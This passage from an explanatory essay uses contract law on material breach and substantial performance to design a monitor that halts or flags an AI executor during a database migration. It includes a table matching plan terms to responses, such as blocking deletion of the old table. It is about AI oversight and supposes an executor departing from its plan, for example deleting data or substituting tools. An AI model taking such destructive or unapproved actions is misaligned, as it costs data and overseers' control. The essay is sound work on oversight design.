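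Whoever stops the work must predict the consequences correctly. *Walker & Co. v. Harrison* (Chicago-Kent College of Law) warns that a party's own finding of material breach is "fraught with peril". If a court later disagrees, the party that walked away has itself committed a material breach. This risk gives people a reason to hesitate. A monitor faces no penalty for a needless halt, so the engineer has to account for the harm of needless halts when setting its threshold.

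### Marking the terms that need exact compliance

These rules suggest that an engineer should choose a standard for each important term before approving the plan. The migration might use four:

| Term | Standard | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The old table stays until the tables match and a test restore has succeeded | Exact compliance | Block the deletion |
| Every record in the new table is unaltered | Exact compliance, with a chance to cure before the switch | Reject the copy and let the executor try again |
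| The application stays available | Consequences | Log an outage of a few seconds, and step in at three minutes |
| The executor uses the named copying tool | Substantial performance | Ask before a substitution; if one has already happened and the copy is sound, log it |

The first term needs unmistakable wording, such as "The executor may not delete the old table unless and until both checks have succeeded." It also helps if the monitor can check an exact term without making a judgment. In the sublease case, anyone could tell whether the written consent had arrived by 25 February.

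The engineer should mark only a few terms as requiring exact compliance. If every line of the plan required it, the monitor would treat a different copying tool as seriously as a missing backup, and the migration would keep stopping over trivial deviations.

### Courts have time, money and a neutral judge

The comparison with contract law has serious limits. The court ruled on Kent's pipe more than six years after the builders had finished, whereas a monitor may have only seconds to decide. Courts can excuse a departure because they can award damages for it, but damages can't restore customer records once the last copy is gone. A court is also independent of both parties, while the engineer may have written the plan, configured the monitor and led the review.

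The legal tests are still useful when there is time to think. Before approving a plan, the engineer can ask what the company would lose if the executor broke each term, whether anything could make up for the loss, and whether the executor could correct the mistake in time. If the loss would be large and the mistake couldn't be corrected, the term should be an exact condition. At the scheduled stop or after the run, a reviewer can apply all five factors to the departures the monitor has recorded. When the stakes are high, the reviewer should be someone who didn't write the plan.

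This reply is convincing for reviews and for drafting, but it doesn't make materiality a workable instruction for a monitor. Seven judges considered the same pipe at length and split four to three. A monitor told only to halt the executor for "material" departures would have to make the same kind of judgement between one command and the next, so the engineer should settle the dangerous cases in the plan.
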